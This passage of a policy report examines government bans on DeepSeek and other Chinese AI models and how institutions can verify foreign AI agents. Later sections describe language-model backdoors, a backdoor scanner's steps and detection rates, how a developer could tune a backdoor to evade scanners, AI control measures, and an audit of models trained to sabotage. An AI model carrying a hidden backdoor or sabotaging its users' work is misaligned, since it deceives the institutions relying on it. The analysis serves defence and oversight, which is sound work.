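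The reasoning about Chinese law would also apply to companies that the order leaves out. Moonshot is in Beijing and, according to its privacy policy, keeps Kimi users' data in China. Unless another rule prevented it, an agency could obey the order by replacing DeepSeek with Kimi K3, and its files would be no better protected. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and DHS's cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of copying American models' abilities on a large scale. DHS didn't cite that accusation in the order, and copying a competitor's model isn't evidence of spying on a customer.

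The Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that China opposes "overstretching" the idea of national security and turning technology and trade into political issues. Chan reported in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (2026) that DeepSeek itself didn't immediately respond to a request for comment, although the headline suggests that the company had responded to the ban.

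### Products built on DeepSeek's models

The order covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", but it isn't clear how far that phrase extends. Suppose an American company sells the Treasury a translation tool. The tool might send each document to DeepSeek's servers, or it might run a downloaded DeepSeek model on an American host. It might also run a smaller model trained on DeepSeek's answers. DeepSeek published several of these in January 2025, some based on Llama, a model from the American company Meta. Or the tool might contain no DeepSeek model but include code that a programmer wrote with DeepSeek's help.

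The phrase surely covers a tool that sends documents to DeepSeek, and almost certainly one that runs a DeepSeek model in the United States. Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), which reproduces a news report on the order, raises the possibility that the phrase also covers any program written with DeepSeek's help. That reading would be nearly impossible to enforce, because few companies record which model suggested which line of code. It would also be hard to justify, except perhaps for code that nobody had reviewed.

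An agency would struggle to detect even the most dangerous version of the translation tool. Its network logs would show a connection to the American vendor, but not the vendor's server contacting DeepSeek. The monitoring that DHS recommends could catch an employee who opened DeepSeek's website at work, but not a DeepSeek model inside an approved product. A user identified the Kimi model in Cursor only because Cursor had left the model's name in a request, and a vendor that wanted to hide a model could change the name. In practice, an agency must ask its vendors which models they use, and those vendors must ask their own suppliers. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, likewise describes third-party products as a major tracking challenge.

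The report on Slashdot warns that agencies could unintentionally use DeepSeek through a gateway such as OpenRouter. This can happen when a customer lets the gateway choose the model, and an agency can prevent it by listing the models it allows. The report also quotes OpenRouter's statement that it picks the best provider "for your model", but that refers to the company hosting a model the customer has already chosen, so a customer who asks for an American model shouldn't get DeepSeek's.

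No civilian agency is publicly known to have bought or installed a DeepSeek product. The clearest known case of federal use was at the Pentagon, which this order doesn't cover. In January 2025 Bloomberg reported that Defense Department employees had connected their work computers to DeepSeek's chatbot for at least two days before the department began blocking it. The Commerce Department and the Navy have also banned DeepSeek from their devices. The order may therefore have removed few products, but nobody can be sure while agencies can't see which models their vendors use.

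### Other federal and state restrictions

Congress acted on the intelligence agencies first, barring DeepSeek from their national security systems in December 2025 through the annual defence authorisation act, which sets military policy. According to ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, the ban also covers systems that contractors run for the agencies and allows exceptions for national security work and research. The act also requires the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek or its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, and restricts defence contractors' use of it. The Pentagon may also act against AI from other companies in countries such as China and Russia under the same law.

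The intelligence provision names the DeepSeek "application" and any successor application or service. This wording fits the chatbot well, but a lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover a model file running offline. The DHS order avoids that argument by covering all of the company's products and whatever others build with them, but that breadth makes it much harder to enforce.

Congress has restricted DeepSeek on its own systems since early 2025, according to B.T.'s *USA giver egne myndigheder forbud mod brug af kinesisk AI* (2026). Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices in January 2025, and New York, Virginia, Tennessee and other states did the same. These state bans mostly cover state-owned phones and computers, and rarely affect a city's water company or a contractor that uses its own equipment.

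The Pentagon also keeps a list of companies it considers to be working with China's military. Since 30 June 2026 it may not sign contracts with them, and from June 2027 it may not buy their products through other suppliers either. Tencent, which sells the agent QClaw, joined the list in January 2025. The ban applies to everything a listed company sells, so it covers agents created after the Pentagon listed their maker. It doesn't stop private American companies from using these agents.

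Members of Congress have proposed wider bans. Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* describes a Senate bill that would give the White House budget office 60 days to write rules for removing DeepSeek from all executive agencies. The DHS order has since done much of this for civilian agencies. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would go further by having the council list AI products from all foreign adversaries, closing the gap that leaves Kimi available. A January 2026 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would move the council into the president's office. Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

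### Wider bans that the administration considered

In early 2025 the Trump administration discussed restricting ordinary Americans' access to DeepSeek. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that officials were considering removing it from app stores and limiting how American cloud companies could offer its models. In April the New York Times reported that they were also debating whether to bar Americans from using its services. The administration dropped these ideas that year. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley would have gone further by prohibiting imports of Chinese AI technology. Critics warned that people could go to prison under it for downloading a model.

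In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Tom's Hardware reported that the administration was reviving its push for a ban on Chinese models. By early December, the administration had not imposed a general ban on private use. The DeepSeek order, dated the same month, applies only to federal agencies and their contractors.

Despite its hesitation over AI models, the administration has been willing to ban other Chinese products. Over the past year the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) banned imports of new models of Chinese drones and home internet routers, BNN Bloomberg reported, and it has barred new foreign-made humanoid robots. A ban on AI models would be harder to enforce than one on routers, which customs officers can stop at a port, because anyone can copy a model file and many copies are already in the United States. A ban would also raise costs for American companies such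 as Lindy and Coinbase that rely on cheap Chinese models. Diplomacy may have played a part too. Chan reported that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, planned to meet in Shenzhen in mid-November and would probably discuss AI.

The order against DeepSeek could still have effects outside the government. Mayer Brown explains that when the council makes a "specific determination" against communications equipment or services, the FCC must add them to its own list of security risks. It is doubtful whether a language model counts as a communications service, a question that didn't arise with telephone equipment.

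### Security bans and privacy rulings in other countries

Several governments acted against DeepSeek within weeks of its sudden success in January 2025. Some of these actions were security decisions about what officials could use. Others were rulings by privacy regulators, which protect everyone's personal data but don't judge whether a product is safe for a ministry. People often count both kinds of action as bans.

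On 4 February 2025, Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered federal bodies, on security grounds, to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from all government systems and devices and to report when they had finished. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke called the approach "country-agnostic", meaning that it was based on risk and not on the company's country of origin. But the order named one Chinese company, and the government published little of the assessment behind it.

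A few days earlier, Taiwan's digital ministry had told government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use DeepSeek. The ban also covered public schools and state-owned companies. It therefore applied to power and water companies, which most of the American measures do not cover. Taiwan has reason to be stricter, since Beijing claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. In November 2025, nine months after the ban, Taiwan's National Security Bureau published the government's most detailed evidence, from tests of DeepSeek and four other Chinese chatbots. It said the chatbots collected too much data and gave answers that favoured Beijing.

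South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times. The country's privacy regulator separately objected to the app's undisclosed data transfers. DeepSeek could satisfy the regulator by changing its conduct, but those changes gave the defence ministry no reason to unblock the app, because the ministry didn't want its staff's questions to reach a Chinese company.

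Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored that data. DeepSeek's companies replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The authority found this answer "completely insufficient" and ordered them on 30 January 2025 to stop processing Italians' data. The order didn't forbid Italians from using DeepSeek's models, and a ministry that ran one on its own servers would not have been sending DeepSeek any personal data.

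Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported DeepSeek's apps to Apple and Google as illegal content in June 2025. DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data received protection in China equivalent to the EU's. The Irish regulator had fined TikTok for the same failure two months earlier. But DeepSeek had no office in the EU, so a fine would have been hard to collect, and Kamp instead asked Apple and Google to decide whether to remove the apps.

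In July 2025 the Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, published a warning about DeepSeek, and the government banned DeepSeek's products in the state administration. NÚKIB cited weak protection of data in transit, the amount of data that DeepSeek collected and the influence of the Chinese state. It exempted open models that an institution runs locally without contact with DeepSeek's servers, which is the most useful distinction for AI agents. A Czech ministry can therefore run a DeepSeek model on its own server, which the American order forbids the Treasury to do. The exemption fits the stated risks better than the American order does, since nearly all of them come from sending data to DeepSeek, but it accepts the risk of a backdoor in the model. It is also easier to apply, because a ministry can more easily check whether its own server connects to the internet than whether a vendor once used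 DeepSeek.

### China's limits on foreign AI and software

China restricted foreign software in its government long before any country banned DeepSeek. In 2014 it barred Microsoft's Windows 8 from new government computers and dropped Kaspersky and the American company Symantec from its list of approved antivirus suppliers, leaving only Chinese ones. Purchasing guidelines from December 2023 steer government offices towards processors and operating systems that state testers have approved as "safe and reliable", and the approved operating systems were all Chinese.

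In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told domestic companies to stop using security software from several American and Israeli firms, including Palo Alto Networks and Check Point. Its sources said officials feared that the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad. The US Commerce Department gave much the same reason for banning Kaspersky. China's complaint that Washington stretches the idea of national security is less convincing because Beijing uses the same argument. DeepSeek can also examine the case against it more easily than the American and Israeli companies can examine theirs, because DHS published its order, while the Chinese instruction became known only through anonymous sources.

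For AI models, China relies mainly on registration. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if their service could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most chatbots. Under a technical standard from February 2024, they must test their models on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a larger collection, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The standard lists 31 kinds of risk, starting with content that threatens state power or "core socialist values". A company that builds its service on someone else's model must use a registered one.

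Chinese authorities had approved more than 40 models by January 2024, all of them Chinese. A Chinese company therefore couldn't legally put an unregistered American model inside a public chatbot, even if it ran the model on its own servers in China. This rule resembles the American ban on products built with DeepSeek, but it covers every unregistered model and the whole public market. It doesn't apply to a company that uses a model only internally. The approval tests focus on a model's answers, so they reveal little about whether a foreign government could read users' files. American models are absent partly because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China.

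Chinese officials have treated agents as a separate problem, whatever their origin. In February 2026 the industry ministry warned that badly configured copies of OpenClaw, an agent created by an Austrian programmer, could expose users to cyberattacks and leaks. In March Bloomberg reported that state agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices not to install it on office computers. Most Chinese users connected OpenClaw to Chinese models, and the notices reflected concern about how much the program could read and do rather than distrust of foreign AI. Meanwhile, some Chinese local governments were offering subsidies to companies that built on OpenClaw.

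China may soon limit exports of its AI models also. Chan reported that Beijing proposed in mid-October to restrict exports of certain advanced models. If the restrictions apply to published weights, foreign institutions could lose access to new Chinese models even without banning them, although they could keep running the copies they already have.

| Measure | Target | Users bound | Evidence published |
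|---|---|---|---|
| US DHS order, 2026 | Company, its models and derived products | Federal civilian agencies and their contractors | Summary of risks; the council's recommendation is secret |
| US intelligence provision, 2025 | DeepSeek app and successor services | Intelligence agencies and contractors running their systems | None in the provision |
| US state bans | Mostly apps | State employees and devices | Usually a short statement |
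| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies | Company, whatever it sells | Pentagon buyers | Company names, with little explanation |
| Australia, 2025 | Company's products, apps and web services | Federal government bodies | Short statement of risk |
| Taiwan, 2025 | DeepSeek's products | Government, schools, state companies and critical infrastructure | Short statement; app tests nine months later |
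| South Korean ministries, 2025 | DeepSeek service | Ministry staff | General concerns about data |
| Italian privacy order, 2025 | Processing of personal data | DeepSeek's companies | Published decision |
| Berlin privacy complaint, 2025 | App | Apple and Google, which had to review it | Published legal reasons |
| Czech ban, 2025 | Company's products, but not isolated local models | State administration | Published warning with reasons |
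| Chinese notices on security software, 2026 | Named American and Israeli companies | Chinese companies | None; known through press reports |
| Chinese notices on OpenClaw, 2026 | Agent software | State agencies, state companies and banks | Public warning about security flaws |
| Chinese model registration, since 2023 | Any unregistered model | Companies serving the public | Test standard, but not detailed results |

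## What technical verification can and cannot show

The Czech government lets its ministries run DeepSeek's models on servers that have no contact with the company. An engineer can check that a server meets this condition, but no existing test can determine whether the model on it has a backdoor.

An institution considering a foreign-controlled AI agent needs evidence about where the institution's data goes and what the model will do. Engineers have decades of experience inspecting networks, accounts and logs for evidence about data. Evidence about behaviour comes from experiments on the model, which is a much younger field. A good result on one question provides little evidence about the other.

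### Local hosting and blocked connections

Suppose the trade ministry downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own server. The simplest test is to unplug the server from the internet and ask the agent for a briefing. If the agent still works, it needs nothing from the developer. The test doesn't show whether the server would send data out once reconnected, so the ministry should also block outgoing connections with a firewall. The block has to cover name lookups, the requests a computer makes to find a website's address, because a program can hide text in the names it looks up.

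Blocking traffic gives more assurance than recording it. If engineers record the server's traffic for a month and see no files leave, they still cannot rule out a hidden function that is waiting for a certain date or document. A firewall stops the transfer whatever the trigger, as long as the server has no other way out, such as a forgotten maintenance connection. The ministry can check this by running a harmless program on the server that tries to send a file out by every route the engineers can think of.

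A downloaded model can also come with ordinary malware. Microsoft warns that an attacker can hide code in a model's files that runs when the model is loaded. Malware scanners can look for this, and the ministry can reduce the risk further by accepting only file formats that store numbers and no programs.

### Accounts, logs and agent software

Under the principle of least privilege, an account gets only the access its task requires. For the briefing, the agent needs one shared folder and a month of email from a few correspondents. If its account can open nothing else, even a hijacked agent can't read the minister's mailbox. The mail server and file system have to enforce this limit, because a written instruction to stay out of other folders offers no protection if the model has a backdoor or the agent is hijacked.

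Logs should record every file the agent opens, every tool it uses and every message it sends, and the ministry should keep them on a machine that the agent can't reach. Logs help investigators reconstruct an incident, but only if someone notices it. A log might show that the agent read a draft tariff schedule, but not why it left one clause out of the summary.

Agent software is ordinary code, so reviewers can read it, find each place where it contacts an outside address and remove the connections the ministry doesn't need. They can then build the program themselves from the code they have read, which avoids having to check that a supplied program matches its source code, a problem that occupied Huawei's British inspectors for a decade. But the reviewed program will still carry out any command the model generates that the program's permissions allow.

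| Measure | What a successful check establishes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Local hosting | The developer doesn't receive the ministry's files in normal use | Other software on the server may send data out |
| Blocked outgoing connections | Nothing on the server can send files out by the blocked routes | Someone may overlook a route, and the agent can still damage files or give bad advice |
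| Least-privilege account | The agent can reach only certain files and tools | It can misuse everything within that limit |
| Logging | What the agent read, sent and changed | Harm may go unnoticed, and the log doesn't explain the model's choices |
| Review of agent software | What this version of the program can do | The model can make harmful requests, and the next version may differ |

A ministry that uses a hosted agent can limit what the agent reads and log everything it sends, but it can't inspect what happens to the data after it leaves the ministry's network. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, makes the same point about connected vehicles, arguing that the country where the cars are driven is unlikely to learn fully how outsiders use the data.

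### When the agent needs email or the web

A fully isolated agent can't do much of the work that people want agents for. If the ministry connects it to email or the web, information can leak through that connection and attackers can use it to try to hijack the agent.

The ministry could allow web access only to a list of approved sites. This reduces leaks but doesn't prevent them, because a request to an approved site can carry text in the page address, which the site's owner can read. A better arrangement is to divide the work between two agents. One searches the web and has no access to the ministry's files, while the other reads the files and the search results but has no outside connection. A malicious web page could still hijack the agent that reads the files and spoil the briefing, but that agent couldn't send anything out. The searches will be less precise, though, because the agent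 making them doesn't know what is in the files.

The agent can draft emails and leave an official to send them. If each of the ministry's 200 officials spends a minute checking each of 20 drafts a day, the ministry loses about 67 working hours daily. Many officials would probably start approving drafts without reading them. The ministry could require approval only for messages to outside addresses, but then a hijacked agent could send a file to a colleague whose agent has wider permissions. The ministry can rule out leaks from an isolated server, but it can only make them less likely once an agent can communicate.

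### Ruter's test of two buses

A Norwegian test shows how much an institution can learn about a foreign product's connections without the manufacturer's help. Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo region, has more than 100 buses from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong. In 2025 it examined a new Yutong bus and a three-year-old bus from VDL, a Dutch company. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* says the operator wanted to know whether the cameras could send pictures out and whether the manufacturers could interfere with the buses remotely.

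The engineers tested the Yutong bus inside a mountain, at a site that blocked all radio signals, to prevent outside interference. A photograph published by Newsday shows the bus there on 14 August.

The Yutong bus had a mobile connection through a Romanian SIM card. Yutong could use it to run diagnostics, send software updates and reach the control system for the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable, but it couldn't drive the bus remotely. The cameras had no internet connection. The VDL bus couldn't receive updates over the air, so mechanics had to plug in a cable to change its software, according to ScandAsia's *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses*. Experts also found security flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses, and the platform's provider has since dealt with them.

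The Yutong bus was easy to isolate because its systems have few links to each other and its critical functions have only one connection to the outside. Ruter began introducing a delay on incoming signals so that its engineers can inspect updates before they reach the bus. It is also developing firewalls to keep control of the buses local and will impose stricter security requirements on future purchases.

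The test showed that Yutong had a means of disabling the bus, but produced no evidence that Yutong had used it or planned to. It also can't support a general comparison between Chinese and European buses, because the VDL bus was safer from remote interference only in that it lacked remote updates, and Ruter didn't test a new European bus that had them. Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025) quotes the Danish operator Movia as saying that the Norwegian advisers considered this a problem for all vehicles with such electronics. Yutong replied that it stores bus data in Germany and uses it only for maintenance and improvement, which doesn't address its ability to disable a bus.

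Ruter's approach would work well for agent software. A ministry could run the software in isolation, see which addresses it tries to contact, and hold back each update until someone has read it. But an agent with email and web access has many more connections than the bus, and engineers can't read a new model the way they read a software update. Ruter warns that the next generation of buses will be more integrated and harder to secure.

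### What traffic records leave out

Another Norwegian project, Lion Cage, recorded the traffic of a single car from the Chinese manufacturer Nio. *Evaluating Data Security in Chinese Drones and Smart Vehicles* (Creemers and Lee, 2025) reports that the car made more than 200,000 domain name lookups in seven months and that almost 90% led to servers in China. Most of the traffic came from one unencrypted file that the car kept downloading from a server in Beijing, and the researchers couldn't work out what the file was for. They could see which other servers the car exchanged encrypted data with, but they couldn't read the data.

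Amazon's servers in Germany delivered the car's software updates, but one of the researchers doubted that anyone there analysed the code. A trusted host may therefore deliver an update without checking it.

A ministry can learn more about its own agent than the Lion Cage researchers learned about the car, because the ministry controls the software and can record the text before encryption. But complete records wouldn't settle whether to trust the maker. Creemers and Lee found no glaring security flaws in the Chinese cars they studied and concluded that the risk depended on how much pressure the Chinese authorities might put on the companies.

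### Why reading weights is unlike reading code

In an ordinary program, a developer might write a rule that messages to outside addresses need approval, and a reviewer can find and check it. A model's weights contain no such written rule. They are billions of numbers that training adjusts in small steps until the model's output resembles its training examples. A single behaviour can depend on many of those numbers, most of which also affect other behaviours. A reviewer can therefore see every number in a downloaded model and still not know what the model will do when it reads a certain document.

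The training data would be easier to read, but there is far too much of it to check. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. At 1,150 tokens each, those documents total about 290,000 tokens, or about three in every billion tokens of a 100-trillion-token training set. A developer that planted a backdoor would also have no reason to publish the documents it used.

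Retraining the model doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. Microsoft notes that Anthropic tried several kinds of safety training on backdoored models, and none worked.

### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

In February 2026 a team at Microsoft published a method for finding backdoors in models whose weights are available, in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). The method assumes that the tester knows neither the trigger nor what the backdoor does. It relies on models' tendency to memorise some of their training examples. The team found that models with backdoors memorise the malicious examples especially well.

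The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. A model with a backdoor often produces pieces of the examples that taught it the backdoor, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings of text that keep recurring in this output and treats them as possible triggers.
3. It puts each possible trigger in front of ordinary questions and measures three signals. With a real trigger, the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the question, its output becomes less random, and its answers move away from what it would normally write. The scanner combines these signals into one score.
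4. It takes the ten candidates with the best scores and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor.

The team tested 47 models with backdoors, 45 of which it had made itself. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner caught 36 (88%). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner caught five. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would have about a 25% chance of the same result.

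The largest model in the tests had 14 billion parameters, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. The team mainly studied backdoors that had a fixed trigger phrase and were added late in training. Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the backdoor produces a fixed response and that it may miss some other types. The scanner also can't check models available only through the provider's servers.

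### Triggers that depend on meaning

A state that wanted to spy on or mislead a trade ministry would probably choose a subject as the trigger, rather than a strange phrase that someone would have to get into the ministry's documents. For example, the model might give worse advice whenever a document discussed tariffs on Chinese electric cars.

The scanner's first step seems to work poorly on such backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor activated when a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that wouldn't have activated it. The experiment copied only the part of Microsoft's method that makes the model leak its training examples, and used a single setting, so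 the full scanner might do somewhat better.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried an easier task, in which the tester already knew what the backdoor did and only had to find the trigger. Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Testers can also guess at triggers, as CrowdStrike did when it varied the client named in its prompts to DeepSeek-R1. A ministry could do the same with topics from its own work, but it would miss any trigger nobody thought to try.

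### What auditors need to see

In controlled exercises such as the one in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), auditors with access to a model's weights and training data found planted goals that auditors limited to queries missed. The training data may have mattered more than the weights. In *AuditBench* (2026), tools that examined a model's internal workings did worse than the best tools that only queried it. An institution that downloads a Chinese open-weight model gets the weights but not the full training data, so it has less information than the successful auditors had.

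A foreign government can inspect a downloaded Chinese model more thoroughly than a leading American model that is closed. A ministry in India, for example, can't run Microsoft's scanner on a closed American model, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* notes that most outside auditors can only query a model.

The auditor's loyalties matter too. The foundation argues that agencies under the American president have little incentive to look for hidden behaviour that favours the president, and wants Congress to create a separate evaluator. India has the same reason not to rely on American tests of American models. Creemers and Lee raise a similar concern about Chinese companies, which increasingly assess the security of Chinese cars for the European market in partnership with European certifiers.

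### What a clean result is worth

Even a good test leaves some chance that a model which passes has a backdoor. That chance depends on how likely a backdoor was before the test, how many backdoors the test catches, and how often it flags clean models by mistake:

chance of a backdoor after a clean result = (prior × miss rate) ÷ [(prior × miss rate) + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

The prior is the estimated chance, before testing, that a system has a backdoor, and the miss rate is the share of backdoors the test fails to catch. Suppose the prior is 5%. This figure is an assumption, because nobody has measured how often states plant backdoors.

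If 50 of 1,000 models have a backdoor, a test that catches 90% of backdoors misses 5 of them. If the test also flags 1% of clean models by mistake, about 940 of the 950 clean models pass. So 5 of the roughly 945 models that pass, or about 0.5%, have a backdoor. If the test catches only 60% of backdoors, it misses 20, and the share rises to about 2%.

| Share of backdoors caught | Backdoored models that pass, out of 1,000 tested | Chance that a model which passes has a backdoor |
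|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 60% | 20 | 2.1% |
| 1%, the same as the false-alarm rate | 49.5 | 5.0% |

A test that flags backdoored models no more often than clean ones leaves the ministry exactly where it started.

The false-alarm rate barely affects how much a clean result can be trusted, but it matters a lot when the test flags a model. With a 90% catch rate and 1% false alarms, about 83% of flagged models have a backdoor. If the false-alarm rate were 10%, which the Microsoft results don't rule out, only about 32% would have one.

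The remaining risk also depends on the prior. A ministry that expects to be a target might start with a prior of 20%, and a clean result from the better test would then leave about a 2.5% chance of a backdoor. Running both tests would help if they missed different backdoors. With the original 5% prior, 2 of the 50 backdoors would then escape both. But if both tests depend on the model leaking its trigger, a backdoor that escapes one will probably escape the other.

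### Why nobody knows the catch rate against a state's design

The published detection rates come from tests on backdoors that researchers planted themselves. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme of the US intelligence agencies, describes one set of language models in which about half had backdoors, each triggered by a random sentence of 5 to 20 words. A detector's score on that set measures how well it finds backdoors of that kind. No confirmed example of a backdoor planted by a state in a major language model is publicly available, so researchers can't measure how well their tools would find one.

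A state could also run a published tool such as Microsoft's scanner on its own model, change the backdoor until the scanner misses it, and then release the model. The scanner caught 88% of the fixed-sentence backdoors in the laboratory, but its catch rate against a backdoor altered in this way would be close to zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use extra training to make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, which would remove one of the scanner's advantages.

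Such changes can quickly defeat a test, including a newer one that analyses a model's weights without running it. Using this method, Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, all in small models with fewer than half a billion parameters. In eight models adapted to resist the method, the trigger was still detectable in places, but the method no longer ranked it first overall. Khilar explains this failure but doesn't fix it.

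Testers also have some advantages. A government can keep its best tests secret so that a foreign developer can't practise against them. It can also keep a downloaded copy of a model, which the developer can't change, and scan it again whenever a better method appears. Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government organise exercises in which security companies try to poison leading models. If the companies kept their methods from the testers, the testers' detection rates would be more realistic, though they still wouldn't show what a hostile intelligence service can do.

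### Working with a model that might have a backdoor

An institution can also reduce the damage a backdoor could do by assuming that a model may be compromised, then restricting and monitoring it. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach AI control. They suggest isolating the agent, limiting its permissions, logging its actions for human review, and reading the reasoning that some models write out before they act.

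Another suggestion is to buy models from several developers and have them check each other's work. At the trade ministry, an American model could compare a Chinese model's summary with the original documents and point out anything missing. A backdoor in the Chinese model would then have to escape detection by a model from a developer that Beijing doesn't direct. Both models could still make the same mistake, and text hidden in a document might hijack both.

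Monitoring works best when harm is easy to recognise. A program can reliably block an attempt to email 500 files to an unknown address. It will have more trouble detecting a security flaw that looks like an ordinary programming mistake, or a summary that is accurate but puts the most important point last. So a model whose safety is uncertain could be acceptable for sorting an archive but not for writing the code that controls who can log in.

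### A one-week evaluation of Kimi K3

Governments can test a new model quickly when they know what they are looking for. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testing bodies, published a joint assessment seven days later. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting known flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The two bodies also asked it to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its safeguards didn't prevent it from trying, and it reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts.

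These results help a government judge what criminals could do with Kimi K3, but they give it almost no evidence about whether a ministry can safely use the model. The assessment reports no search for backdoors and no examination of where Moonshot's service sends its users' data. The hacking tests were also selective, which the two institutes attribute to how the model was hosted. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, four days after the assessment came out, so outsiders couldn't yet have scanned them.

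Hacking tests are fast partly because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Testers searching for a backdoor have no similar check to tell them when they are done, because they don't know what triggers the backdoor or what it does.

Auditors can also find some kinds of bad behaviour quickly. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated tool ran about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor then identified all five models correctly within two hours. The tool's summary had exposed only one of the three saboteurs. None of the three had learned to hide its behaviour, but a state would surely try to make its agent do so. They also misbehaved mostly on Anthropic's own work, which suggests that a ministry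 should test an agent on tasks like the ministry's own as well as on standard questions.

### Updates after the test

A test result applies only to the version the testers examined. For a downloaded model, a checksum confirms that the server is still running that version. If the institution trains the model further on its own documents, it has a new model to test. It also has to reconsider the risk when it gives the same model new tools, since an agent that was safe without web access may not be safe with it.

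For hosted agents, Banerjee and Aarne propose that providers regularly confirm that the model they are running matches a reference copy, ideally through security hardware that the provider's staff can't easily override. This would reveal a swapped model if the customer trusted both the hardware and the evaluation of the reference copy. It wouldn't reveal a change to the hidden instructions that a provider adds to each request. Those instructions could contain a backdoor's trigger, so the provider would also have to prove that they hadn't changed.

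The risk of a backdoor also accumulates with each new version. Suppose the ministry adopts a new model every three months for three years, and each that passes the better test has a 0.5% chance of containing a backdoor. If the versions were independent, the chance that at least one of the twelve had a backdoor would be about 6%, or about 22% with the weaker test. The true figures are likely to be lower, because versions from one developer aren't independent, and a company that has never planted a backdoor probably won't plant one in its next version. But a government could order a backdoor at any time, even from a developer with a good record.

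The ministry could keep one tested model for years, but it would miss improvements, including better resistance to hijacking. When an urgent security fix for the agent software arrives, the ministry can disconnect the agent from email and the web until it has reviewed and installed the update. The agent is less useful for those few days. An electricity operator that relies on an agent around the clock would find this harder, so it needs to keep a way of working without one.

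## Whether a vehicle-style rule could cover AI agents

Instead of leaving each institution to test its own agents, a government could prohibit a whole class of technology because of who makes it, as the US Commerce Department did with cars. The law firm Covington (2025) says the vehicle rule aims to reduce the risks of data theft and remote manipulation by foreign adversaries. Governments have the same two worries about agents, but agents differ from cars in ways that affect whether a similar rule would work.

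### How agents compare with cars

| Feature | Connected car | AI agent in an institution | Which is the greater problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can observe | Places, faces and voices near the car | Documents, email and the questions officials ask | Agent, for most institutions |
| Remote control | The maker can reach some systems over a mobile link | A hosted model chooses every step on the provider's servers | Hosted agent |
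| Updates | The maker sends new software to the car | The provider changes its own servers, and the customer installs nothing | Hosted agent |
| Physical harm | Crashes and blocked roads | Only through equipment the agent can command | Car |
| Numbers in use | Few Chinese cars on American roads when the rule appeared | Chinese models already common in American companies | Agent |
| Replacement | Owners keep a car for years | Many users can change models within weeks | Car |
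| Import control | Customs officers can stop a car at a port | Anyone can download a model file | Agent |

The vehicle rule restricts the parts that send camera and lidar data out of the car, but not the sensors themselves. A rule can't separate reading from sending in a hosted agent, because the agent reads a file by sending it to the provider. The agent also depends more on its remote link. A car can drive without a connection to its maker, but a hosted agent does nothing until the provider's server returns the next step.

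Cars are more physically dangerous than AI agents, partly because a driver can't deny the car's software access to the brakes, while an electricity operator can refuse to let its agent send commands to equipment.

A ban on Chinese models would be more disruptive than the vehicle rule, which mostly kept out products that had not yet arrived, because many American companies already rely on these models. A July letter from Senator Cotton's office cites an estimate that nearly 80% of American startups build on Chinese models. That seems too high, since the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes a survey of startup founders in which nearly half used open-weight models from any country. The 80% may be a share of the startups that already use open models.

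Because AI models are easy to replace, a ban on them is cheaper to obey, but the case for acting early is also weaker. Cars sold this year will still be on the road in the late 2030s, so the Commerce Department had a good reason to act before it had proof of misuse. If a government finds a problem with an AI model next year, it can tell institutions to switch then, provided they have kept an alternative ready.

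### Copies that nobody can recall

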